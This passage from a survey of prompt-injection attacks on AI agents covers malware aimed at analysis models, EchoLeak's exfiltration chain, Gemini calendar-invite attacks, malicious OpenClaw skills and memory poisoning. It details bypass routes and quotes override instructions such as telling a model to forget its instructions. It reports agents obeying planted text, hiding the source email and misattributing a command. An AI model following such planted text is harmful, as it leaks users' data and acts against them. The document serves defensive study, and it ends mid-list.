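Developers train models on examples of injections so that they learn to carry on with the user's task, and this works well against familiar kinds of commands. When Choi, Kim and colleagues ran 935 planted commands from AgentDojo, a standard test set, against an agent using GPT-5.2, 0.2% succeeded. When they gave the same agent 108 attacks with false data, 49.1% succeeded. The training had taught the model to distinguish instructions from data, but resisting these attacks requires distinguishing trustworthy data from untrustworthy data. Malware detectors showed the same weakness when their developers trained them on one attack and tested them with another.

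An input filter is a separate model that checks text before the main model reads it. Meta's input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged 326 of the 935 commands and none of the 108 false-data attacks. An output filter checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. Choi, Kim and colleagues tested one that allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because the actions fit the request. It referred the other 14 to a human reviewer, but its stated reason was correct in only one case, so the reviewer would usually have looked for the wrong problem.

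Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks overstates how well it works, since real attackers can change their text until it gets through. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others (2025), separate from the Gmail study, in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. Besides the fixed message, Reflection's report describes Gray Swan's attacks on Beam using Shade, a program trained to find injections, which could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade eventually succeeded in most scenarios. It ran in different agent software and on different tasks, so its results can't be compared directly with those for the fixed message. Even so, they show that a model that resists one fixed message more than 96% of the time may not resist an attacker who keeps trying.

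Restricting what the agent can do with untrusted data gives stronger protection, but it can also stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. Only a strict version of CaMeL, a system that labels untrusted data and tracks it through every step, stopped all 108 false-data attacks. With it, the agent completed 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it. Adding random codes to the names of data fields, so that an attacker couldn't forge them, cut the attacks' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

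### Malware that tries to talk to the analyst's model

Almost all the text that a language model reads when it analyses malware comes from an adversary. Analysis software first extracts the program's readable strings, imports and other details, or uses a decompiler to turn the machine code back into something like source code. It passes the results to the model, which explains what the program seems to do and may give a verdict on whether it is malicious. VirusTotal and Microsoft both offer such tools. Whoever wrote the program chose its strings, so they can include a message to the model.

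Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware program that somebody in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author had named it Skynet. It looked unfinished, because it collected some files from the victim's computer but only printed them on the screen. In one string, the author told any model reading the code to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tried the string on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The company could only guess whether the author had meant it seriously.

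Better-made planted text can mislead the model. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that prints a greeting. After reading the planted text, the model reports that the program prints the start of the Fibonacci sequence. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that a neural network can detect such strings in a program, but less well if the program's author has hidden them from the decompiler's list of strings.

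A year after Skynet, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analysed a program with a far more elaborate message to the model. Unlike Skynet, this program is capable malware. It steals browser data and passwords from Apple computers and lets its operator run commands on them. SentinelLABS, a security company's research group, links it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file when SentinelLABS wrote its report.

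The program contains 3.5 KB of text with 38 fake system messages. Some say that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities. The markers around the messages imitate those that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from the sample. SentinelLABS concludes that the messages are meant to make a model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

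Most of this is false data. The messages describe a broken session, and a model that treats them as real may stop its analysis without being told to call the file harmless. That makes Gaslight closer to the attacks of Choi, Kim and colleagues than to Skynet. It is unknown whether the messages work, because SentinelLABS examined the program's code and reports no test on a model. The sample is evidence of what its developers intended, and perhaps of which tools they expected analysts to use.

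SentinelLABS lists two related samples from supply-chain attacks, in which criminals tamper with software that other programmers then install. A program from the Hades campaign opens with a fake injection header meant to confuse AI-assisted analysis. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud contains a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from examining the code. SentinelLABS gives no success rate for either.

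### A cover story for a malicious file

The best evidence on whether a false account can mislead an analysing model comes from *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026). They added a small section of never-executed content to real malware. The section falsely presented the program as part of a legitimate security product, so that watching the screen or the keyboard would seem normal. It contained no instructions to the model, and the suspicious features all stayed visible.

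Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 35 of the 50 Windows samples as malicious. With the cover story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as harmless. A direct command to change the verdict worked on none of them. Stories that fit the evidence better were more effective. A claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts to harmless, while the story about a security product changed 83%, even without the supporting details of the full attack. The full attack produced a harmless verdict only 40% of the time on 40 samples of Linux malware, which mostly resembled programs for hijacking household devices.

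GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called an altered Windows file harmless, but they gave a verdict weaker than "malicious" for 71% and 43% of the same 35 files, respectively. A company that inspects the most serious alerts first might then look at these files later, or not at all. The percentages may overstate the effect, because Choi, Jung and colleagues chose the files by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have been less certain about some of them from the start.

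Claude often resisted by treating the story itself as suspicious, noting that legitimate products seldom contain text explaining to an analyst why they are innocent. The researchers tried to make Gemini equally sceptical with a prompt saying that strings and metadata come from the attacker and that the model must verify any claims in them. Gemini then judged 15 of the 35 files harmless, down from 29. Because all the samples were malware, the test can't show how often this prompt would make the model suspect a real security product, which has similar features and a similar but true story.

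Ordinary software can check some of these claims better than a language model. If text in a file names a certain company as its source, a program can verify the company's digital signature and mark the claim as true, false or unconfirmed for the model. Choi, Jung and colleagues recommend this because 43% of the malware still passed as harmless with prompting alone.

### When the analysing model can also run commands

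If the model only writes a report, a successful injection produces a wrong verdict, much like a false negative from any other scanner. An analyst may still notice the error, and another detector may stop the file. But Check Point Research describes setups in which the model works directly with the analysis tools and is sometimes allowed to run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. Check Point's researchers made sure their model could do no damage before they tested Skynet.

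With that authority, planted text could make the model act before anyone reads its report. The model might delete the evidence, send out other files or run the malware outside the sandbox, the isolated environment that analysts use for dangerous programs. Malware normally has to find a flaw in the sandbox to escape, but the agent reading its text may already be outside, on a computer with passwords and access to the company's network. Skynet's author asked only for a false verdict, and SentinelLABS describes Gaslight's messages only as an attempt to stop the analysis.

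Programming agents are the closest tested comparison. Choi, Kim and colleagues asked Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI to apply a fix recommended by the maintainer of a software project. A stranger had posted a command on the project's public page, in a comment made to look like a second one from the maintainer. All three agents were ready to run the command. They asked the user for approval first, but their requests wrongly attributed the command to the maintainer. In another test, the planted text was a fake record of a code review, and the agents accepted a malicious change without examining it. Malware could try the same thing with forged output from an analysis tool.

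SentinelLABS advises builders of such systems to treat everything in a sample as adversarial, and to be prepared to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. The second recommendation is hard to follow fully, since a model can't explain a program without seeing any of it. A company can at least run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords, and send any analysis that stops early to a person. It can also let the model raise a file's level of suspicion but never lower it. Text that makes a file seem harmless then can't clear it if another detector has flagged it, just as harmless features can't clear a file when a detector's weights are never negative. But the model also can't save analysts time by dismissing false alarms.

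## Assistants that read untrusted content and can act

A company can run a malware-analysis agent on an isolated machine that stores no passwords. A personal assistant would be of little use there, because people want it to work with their own mail, files and calendar. If it follows instructions in a stranger's text, it acts with the user's permissions.

Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and somebody misleads it into using that authority on their behalf. The problem is older than language models. Suppose a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the operator's billing file to record usage, and lets each user name a file for its output. A user who has no right to touch the billing file can name it as the output file, and the compiler will overwrite it. The permission check passes because the compiler has the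 right to write there, and nothing checks on whose behalf it is writing.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) makes a similar comparison for an attack on Microsoft's assistant. It likens the language model to a suid program, which on Unix systems runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The attacker's email is like an unprivileged program that uses the suid program to reach files it couldn't open itself. A programmer can fix the compiler by having it open the output file with the user's own rights. That fix depends on knowing who asked for what, but a language model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of text.

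### Three conditions for harm

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has all three features of what Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The attacker uses the text to instruct the assistant to send out the private data, so removing any one of the features prevents the theft.

An inbox supplies two of these at once, since it holds private messages and accepts text from anyone. Designers can easily overlook how data can leave the system. An assistant that cannot send mail may still display an image from the web, and the image's address can carry data to the server that hosts it.

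An assistant that reads the user's mail and can write calendar entries can leak private data even without web access, though the route is less obvious. Calendar services send guests an entry's title and notes, so instructions planted in an email could make the assistant invite an outside address to a meeting whose notes contain the data. If the designer forbids guests, the entry can still contain a link with the data in its URL, and the data leaks when the user clicks it.

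If the designer also removes links, and nobody else can see the calendar, theft becomes very difficult, but other harm is still possible. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made Google's Gemini assistant add events to a calendar and delete a random one, using only text in the title of an invitation. The attacker didn't need to learn anything private or send anything out. Sabotage requires only that the attacker can write text the assistant reads, and that the assistant can change something the user cares about. Willison's three conditions therefore describe theft well, but to prevent other harm, a designer has to treat any consequential action as seriously as sending data out, and anything the assistant controls as worth protecting.

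Even an assistant with no tools can do harm if the user acts on a false answer. In one scenario in the Gray Swan competition, for example, participants had to get the assistant to leave an urgent email out of its summary.

### EchoLeak: from one email to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported an attack on it called EchoLeak. One message from a stranger was enough to extract data, even though outsiders cannot talk to Copilot and Copilot could not send email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack through each safeguard.

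The email first had to pass Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. The attackers wrote their instructions as if to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia points out that such a message is hard to distinguish from ordinary office mail, and that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It looks only for material relevant to the user's question. To make the email relevant to many different questions, the researchers made it long, with sections on common office topics, and repeated the instructions in each section. When Copilot retrieved the email, it put a stranger's message in the same context as internal documents. Reddy and Gujral count this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

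The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from answers, but it recognised only links written in the usual way. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, also allows the address to be written separately from the words the user clicks, and the software missed links written that way.

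The user would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot include an image instead. A browser fetches images automatically, and the request delivers the data. Copilot's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images, initially blocked this because the attacker's server was not on it. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from any address it receives. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server at an address containing the stolen data. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because the policy allowed it and the attacker chose what it fetched.

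The email also included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite the email in its answer. The user would have seen at most a broken image.

Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the email or click anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The attacker also can't choose a particular file, since the model can only leak what is in its context, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot retrieved for the question.

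Reddy and Gujral call this the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim, compatible with both, that earlier attacks required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what the attacker could take. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

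### A calendar invitation that opened a window

EchoLeak could only be used to steal data, because Copilot could do little except answer questions. Gemini can also control lights, boilers and windows through Google Home, and it can start apps on an Android phone. Nassi and colleagues attacked it through emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, using only their own accounts and devices.

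Gemini has an orchestrator, a language model that plans the work and assigns it to specialised agents for mail, calendar, home devices and phone functions. The attack on the window went as follows:

1. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from anyone or only from known senders, depending on the user's settings, and the researchers expect most people to leave the default in place.
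2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the calendar agent read the title. Google had designed each agent's context to be private, but the agent passes its output to the orchestrator, and the title was part of the output.
3. The planted text told Gemini to wait for an everyday polite reply. Google did not allow one agent to start another, so the calendar agent could not have called the home agent itself. When the user thanked Gemini, the orchestrator made the call, which it was allowed to do.
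4. The home agent opened the window without asking the user for confirmation.

Google has described several other guardrails, including injection classifiers and user confirmation. Nassi and colleagues write that at the time of their study these either didn't work or weren't yet in place.

The researchers used similar invitations to make Gemini stream video of the user over Zoom and open a web page whose address contained the titles of six meetings. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks the Zoom attack into the stages that analysts use for conventional malware. According to the paper, the attack involved no reconnaissance and gave the attacker no channel for sending new orders. The planted text may take effect again whenever Gemini retrieves the event.

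Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines an attack's likelihood with its impact, which is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The last column gives their estimate of the risk after a developer adds several defences.

| Scenarios | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
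| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive speech, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) are rated high or worse. The study gives 73%, perhaps because it counts two routes to the video attack separately. The evidence varies between scenarios. Nassi and colleagues rely on someone else's demonstration for disinformation, and they describe the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

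The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. Most of the attacks need only an ordinary laptop, a computing graduate's skills and the victim's email address, so they average at least 2.5, or "very likely". The ratings show that these attacks are easy to attempt, but they don't measure how often an attempt succeeds.

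The estimates for a defended assistant are even less certain, because the researchers reasoned about the defences without testing them. They assume an attacker would now need a cluster of GPUs, expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the guardrails and months of preparation. Those assumptions give an average of 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one factor were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six scenarios in the top two rows would be high risks instead of medium ones. Participants in the Gray Swan competition got past well-defended models with ordinary text, so the assumption about GPUs may well be too optimistic.

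The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had since added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

### Copilot, Grok and Manus in 2026

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed the routes Aim Labs had reported, but researchers soon found others. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes an attack devised by the security firm Varonis that starts when the victim clicks a crafted link. The link makes Copilot search the victim's mail or files, and a timing flaw lets an image load while the answer is still appearing. The content security policy again allowed a Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search, to contact the attacker's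 server. Microsoft has fixed this flaw.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another Varonis attack, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's memory. According to the United Nations University, it affected only the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released a patch on 18 August 2026.

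SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), published the same week, describes an attack on Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the firm Adversa, put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions and followed them, sending the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Researchers think guardrails miss such instructions because they scan the text as it arrives, without decrypting it. Grok's maker learned of Adversa's finding in June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report came out in August.

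Manus is an AI agent that can read Gmail and run code. When researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with hidden instructions, Manus warned the user about them. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers noticed that the agent had begun to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised a harmless test command in an obscure encoding, and Manus decoded it and ran it on its server before warning the user. The test showed that a stranger could get Manus to run code by sending an email, though the researchers did not use it to take anything. A check on an agent has to finish before the action starts, and Manus's check depended on recognising the danger in time. Salt Labs reported the flaw, and Manus is no longer vulnerable to this version of the attack.

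The people who found EchoLeak returned to Copilot after the networking company Cato bought Aim Security. On 3 December 2026 they published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. They had used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. In all three, an email got past Microsoft's injection defences, and only the way out differed:

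- An image address sent the data through Bing.
- Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a new document, and Microsoft's background software opened the link.
- Copilot's code interpreter, which was supposed to have no network access, sent the data directly.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the document route could work even after the chat had ended. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. They complained of "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the sequence of flaws supports the complaint. Microsoft has closed individual routes for leaking data, but each new ability to create documents or run code can add another.

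Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and EchoLeak has no known victims either. The clearest attempts outside research are much cruder. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes lawyers in Brazil whose petition included an instruction to the court's AI system to challenge their case only superficially. The system flagged and blocked the instruction. In Connecticut, a man representing himself used white text to hide an instruction in his filings for any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court, which said it did not use AI to review filings, withdrew his right to file electronically. Smith thinks opposing lawyers are more likely than a judge to run such a document through AI software. The assistant would then leak no data and take no action, but the lawyers might rely on a slanted summary.

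### When a service provider steers the advice

A company that sells through an assistant has a commercial reason to slant the assistant's advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, using proactive agents, which make suggestions without waiting for a request. The attacker in the study is a provider that can write only the text accompanying its own product. It cannot see the user's data, change the product's listed facts or give the agent new permissions.

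The provider does not know the user, but the agent has information about both the user and the product. The injected text therefore gives the agent general instructions to keep the product at the centre of the comparison, relate it to what the agent has learned about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The agent then uses the user's own notes or history to promote the product.

Wang and colleagues created 144 test cases, each with three products to choose from. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models took turns simulating the user. The table shows how often the simulated user approved the provider's product, averaged over the six models.

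| Test environment | Ordinary product text | Text with injected directions | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Personal reasons raised approval the most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, instructions to promote the product raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding instructions to use the user's private context raised it to 79.9%. Offers of help without personal reasons did no better than promotion alone. In a separate replay of 43 pairs of saved proposals, simulated users accepted 90.7% of those with correct personal reasons and 55.8% of those without. They rejected every proposal that matched the product to the wrong requirements, regardless of its length.

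Part of the gain may come from better advice rather than deception. With ordinary product text, the assistant in PARE almost never connected the provider's product to the user's needs, so the injected version was also the more helpful pitch. In ProPerSim, the assistant already used personal information without injection, and the increase was smallest there. A fairer comparison would have given all three products equally personal arguments. However, the attack also raised approval of products that were weaker and more expensive, though less often than it did for good ones.

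The products never conflicted with the user's core requirements, and simulated users may be easier to persuade than people spending their own money. Wang and colleagues say their rates do not estimate how real users would behave. They also tested longer conversations in which the provider wanted a commitment, such as an unpaid task. Full approval rose from 8% to 24%, but that is an increase from only two to six of 25 tasks.

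This attack has no exit for a filter to close, because the private data never leaves the assistant. The user gives the final approval.

### What each defence blocks, and what it costs

No filter stops every injection, so designers also limit what an assistant can do after one succeeds. Four approaches are common. Designers can give the assistant only the privileges its task needs, or let it meet at most two of Willison's three conditions. They can also have it make its plan before it reads anything untrusted, as the CaMeL system does, or require it to ask the user before it acts. The table applies each approach to three of the attacks. Its judgements are inferred from how the attacks worked, not from tests.

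| Defence | EchoLeak | Gemini and the window | Provider's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocked if Copilot cannot use outside mail or load images | Blocked if Gemini cannot control windows | Not blocked |
| Two of three conditions | Blocked | Blocked if opening a window counts as a way out | Not blocked |
| Planning before reading | Blocked if displaying an image counts as sending data | Blocked | Not blocked |
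| User confirmation | Blocked if the software asks before loading the image | Blocked if the user reads the request and refuses | Not blocked, since the user agrees |

**Least privilege** limits the damage whatever the attacker writes, because an assistant can't misuse access it doesn't have. It also rules out every feature that needs the missing access. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches apparently let companies stop Copilot from using external messages in certain contexts, so Copilot may also miss relevant information. Designers can preserve more features by granting access separately for each task. For example, summarising the morning's mail does not require access to every file in the company.

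Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off agents they don't need, but don't want safety to depend on users doing so, since most are not security experts. According to TechRadar, Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars, but only 20% to financial accounts.

**Allowing only two of the three conditions** is a rule designers can easily check before building anything. An assistant could read incoming mail and private files but display only plain text, leaving the user to send every reply. It could browse the web and fill in forms without access to personal data. Or it could handle private data and send messages but never read anything an outsider wrote. Each version prevents data theft but leaves out something people want from an assistant. For example, answering a customer's email from the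 company's records requires all three conditions.

The rule also depends on how completely the designer has listed the ways data can leave the system. Before EchoLeak, Copilot could have seemed to meet only two of the conditions, because it could not send mail. An assistant that stores text from a web page in one session and reads private files in the next may meet all three conditions, but never all in the same conversation.

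CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data. One language model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails or web pages but has no tools, and it can return only values, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks those values against a policy before using a tool. If the user asks for a list of upcoming events, the plan has no step that opens a window, and a calendar title cannot add one. Gemini's orchestrator was vulnerable because it kept making decisions after the title had entered its context.

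This design handles fixed tasks well but struggles when the next step depends on what a document says, as when a user asks an assistant to work through a shared to-do list. In tests by Choi, Kim and colleagues, the strict version stopped every false-data attack, but the agent completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. A company might accept CaMeL's limitations for an agent that makes payments but not for one that sorts newsletters. Even strict tracking can't prevent a false summary, because producing a summary was part of the plan.

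**User confirmation** limits an assistant's features the least, which may be why Google relied on it after the calendar study. The usual objection is that people approve requests out of habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. A user would see a malicious request about once every 250 days, after thousands of harmless ones. If by then they read only one request in ten, confirmation will stop at most a tenth of the attacks.

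Reading an approval request may not help if the request is wrong, as when programming agents attributed a stranger's command to the project's maintainer. In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users read every proposal and still approved most of them in all three environments. Simulated users don't get tired or bored, so the study can't measure the effect of habit, but it shows that careful reading is not enough when the assistant supplies the arguments.

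Designers can make confirmation more useful by asking users for it less often. Nassi and colleagues suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside content, and asking only if the results differ. This should catch an assistant that opens a window when the user only asked about the calendar. It would help less when the user asks to accept a meeting proposed by email, because the results would differ every time. The software can also write the confirmation itself, showing the real recipient and the source of the instruction, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account.

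Some actions that the user can easily reverse don't need approval in advance. Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants report what they did and offer a way to undo it, such as a button that closes the window again. An assistant that asks for approval only before actions that can't be undone, such as sending private data to a new address, gives its user fewer requests to approve by habit.

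## Malicious add-ons and corrupted memory in assistants

A prompt injection often hijacks only one request. For example, a planted email may cause the assistant to leak a document, but the attack can't happen again unless the assistant retrieves the same email. An attacker has two main ways to keep influencing the assistant in later sessions, even after the email or web page is gone. The user may install a malicious add-on, or planted text may lead the assistant to save a false note in its memory.

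### Voice add-ons with sound-alike names

Researchers had already studied the first route on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. A user opens an Alexa add-on by saying its name, which the assistant converts to text and looks up. Speech recognition makes some mistakes consistently, so an attacker can register an add-on under the mistaken name. Suppose Alexa usually transcribes "Coal Bank" as "Cole Bank". An attacker who registers an add-on called "Cole Bank" will then receive customers who correctly asked for "Coal Bank". Researchers call this skill squatting, because Alexa's add-ons are known as skills.

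*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 Alexa add-ons that found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Developers could also change the code on their own servers after Amazon had approved the add-on, so it might run code that Amazon had not reviewed. A malicious voice add-on could deceive the user in conversation, but it generally had no access to the user's computer.

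### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025, runs on the user's own machine. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco report that it can run shell commands, read and write files, control a browser and manage mail and calendars. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) found that it never asked for approval before using a tool and did not isolate its tools from the rest of the computer by default. It also kept the keys to the user's other services in an unencrypted file.

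An OpenClaw add-on is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. When the add-on's description seems relevant to a task, the assistant loads the full instructions and follows them with its own privileges. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give the example of an add-on for summarising tables whose last instruction is to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The add-on needs no code to steal the file, because the assistant can already send it.

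Scanners built for code look for known malware or suspicious operations in a program, so they can miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary language, such as a request to upload a file. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a real add-on that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions required the user to download and run a separate program, which several engines did recognise as malware. VirusTotal caught the add-on by having a language model read the instructions and explain what following them would do. An attacker could try to mislead that model too, as some malware authors already have.

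### The ClawHub campaign

Most OpenClaw users get add-ons from its public registry, ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there in early 2026. Antiy dates the first malicious upload, a supposed trading bot, to 27 January. Three more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious add-ons, 354 of them from one account.

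The security company Koi checked all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names such as misspellings of "clawhub", which exploited users' typing errors much as skill squatting exploits an assistant's speech-recognition errors.

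The documentation looked professional but listed a "prerequisite" for users to install. Windows users had to download and open a password-protected archive, which scanners couldn't inspect. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers needed neither a bug in OpenClaw nor a prompt injection, because users ran the malware themselves.

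The remaining six add-ons used other methods. Two hid a backdoor (in the older sense of secret remote access) among hundreds of lines of working code, and it ran during ordinary use. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent OpenClaw's file of keys to the attacker.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they could not review the volume of submissions. By 3 February the community had announced the manual removal of malicious add-ons. Steinberger also added a feature that hides an add-on once three users have reported it. Two days later Antiy could still reach 60 malicious packages from one account, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the malware, because some may have stopped at the prerequisite and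 attackers can inflate popularity figures. Chang and colleagues describe a malicious add-on that somebody had pushed to first place in the registry.

ClawHub then began scanning submissions with VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, nevertheless found five malicious add-ons that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May:

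- Two used the fake prerequisite again, with new servers and a different password stealer.
- One placed its malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.
- One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- One had many users' assistants pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet for a scheme to inflate the price of a token.

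The financial adviser add-on fetched its list of products from the publisher's website every time the assistant used the add-on. The publisher could therefore change the advice after ClawHub had scanned it, just as Alexa developers could change their code after approval. OpenClaw deleted all five add-ons after Unit 42 reported them.

### Why the published counts differ

The academic audit *ClawdPwned* identified 49 likely malicious add-ons, while Koi found seven times as many in a registry only slightly larger than the audit's sample.

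| Source | What it examined | Malicious add-ons |
|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public add-ons | 49, "likely" |
| ThaiCERT | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February | More than 230 |
| Koi, 1 February | All 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy, 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub | 824 |

Most of the campaign arrived in one day, so a sample from before 31 January or after the removals would contain little of ClawHavoc. This may largely explain the low figure in *ClawdPwned*. Koi's later count was more than double its first, but the registry grew faster, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that more than 800 malicious add-ons made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, which doesn't fit Koi's own figures.

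The samples also differ. ThaiCERT's figure covers GitHub as well as ClawHub, but only for six days. Antiy searched ClawHub's history, so its total includes packages that the registry had already removed. Antiy attributes 677 packages to the most active account. VirusTotal had counted 314 from that account three days earlier.

Many of the uploads were copies. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious add-ons from ClawHub, 607 of which used a fake prerequisite. Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates from this collection, which left 193 add-ons, and judged only 148 to be clearly malicious. The total of 703 gives a better idea of how heavily attackers flooded the registry, but 148 is closer to the number of different add-ons a scanner must recognise.

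Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *ClawdPwned* applied a general list of risks in language-model applications, and its examples include a tool for manipulating votes on Reddit, which harms other people more than its user. Yang, Ying and colleagues required evidence of intent to harm the user and put careless but honest add-ons in a separate class. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only the 76 cases its researchers confirmed by hand and states that this is not a total. Many of these counts overlap, so adding them together would count some add-ons more than once.

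### How a false note outlives its source

Removing a malicious add-on doesn't always end its effects. According to Unit 42, some of the early automatic updaters scheduled a job that kept contacting the attacker from the computer after the add-on was gone. *MalSkillBench* describes an add-on that changed the assistant itself, so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. *ClawdPwned* describes another that filled the assistant's memory with content the attacker controlled.

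An attacker can also corrupt an assistant's memory without an add-on. An assistant with memory saves notes about its user and loads some of them into later sessions. If the assistant fetches a document containing the attacker's text, that text can lead it to save a note. The note can then affect answers in later sessions, even though the document is gone.

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint with a travel assistant:

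1. The attacker publishes a page of travel advice with hidden text that recommends a fake provider.
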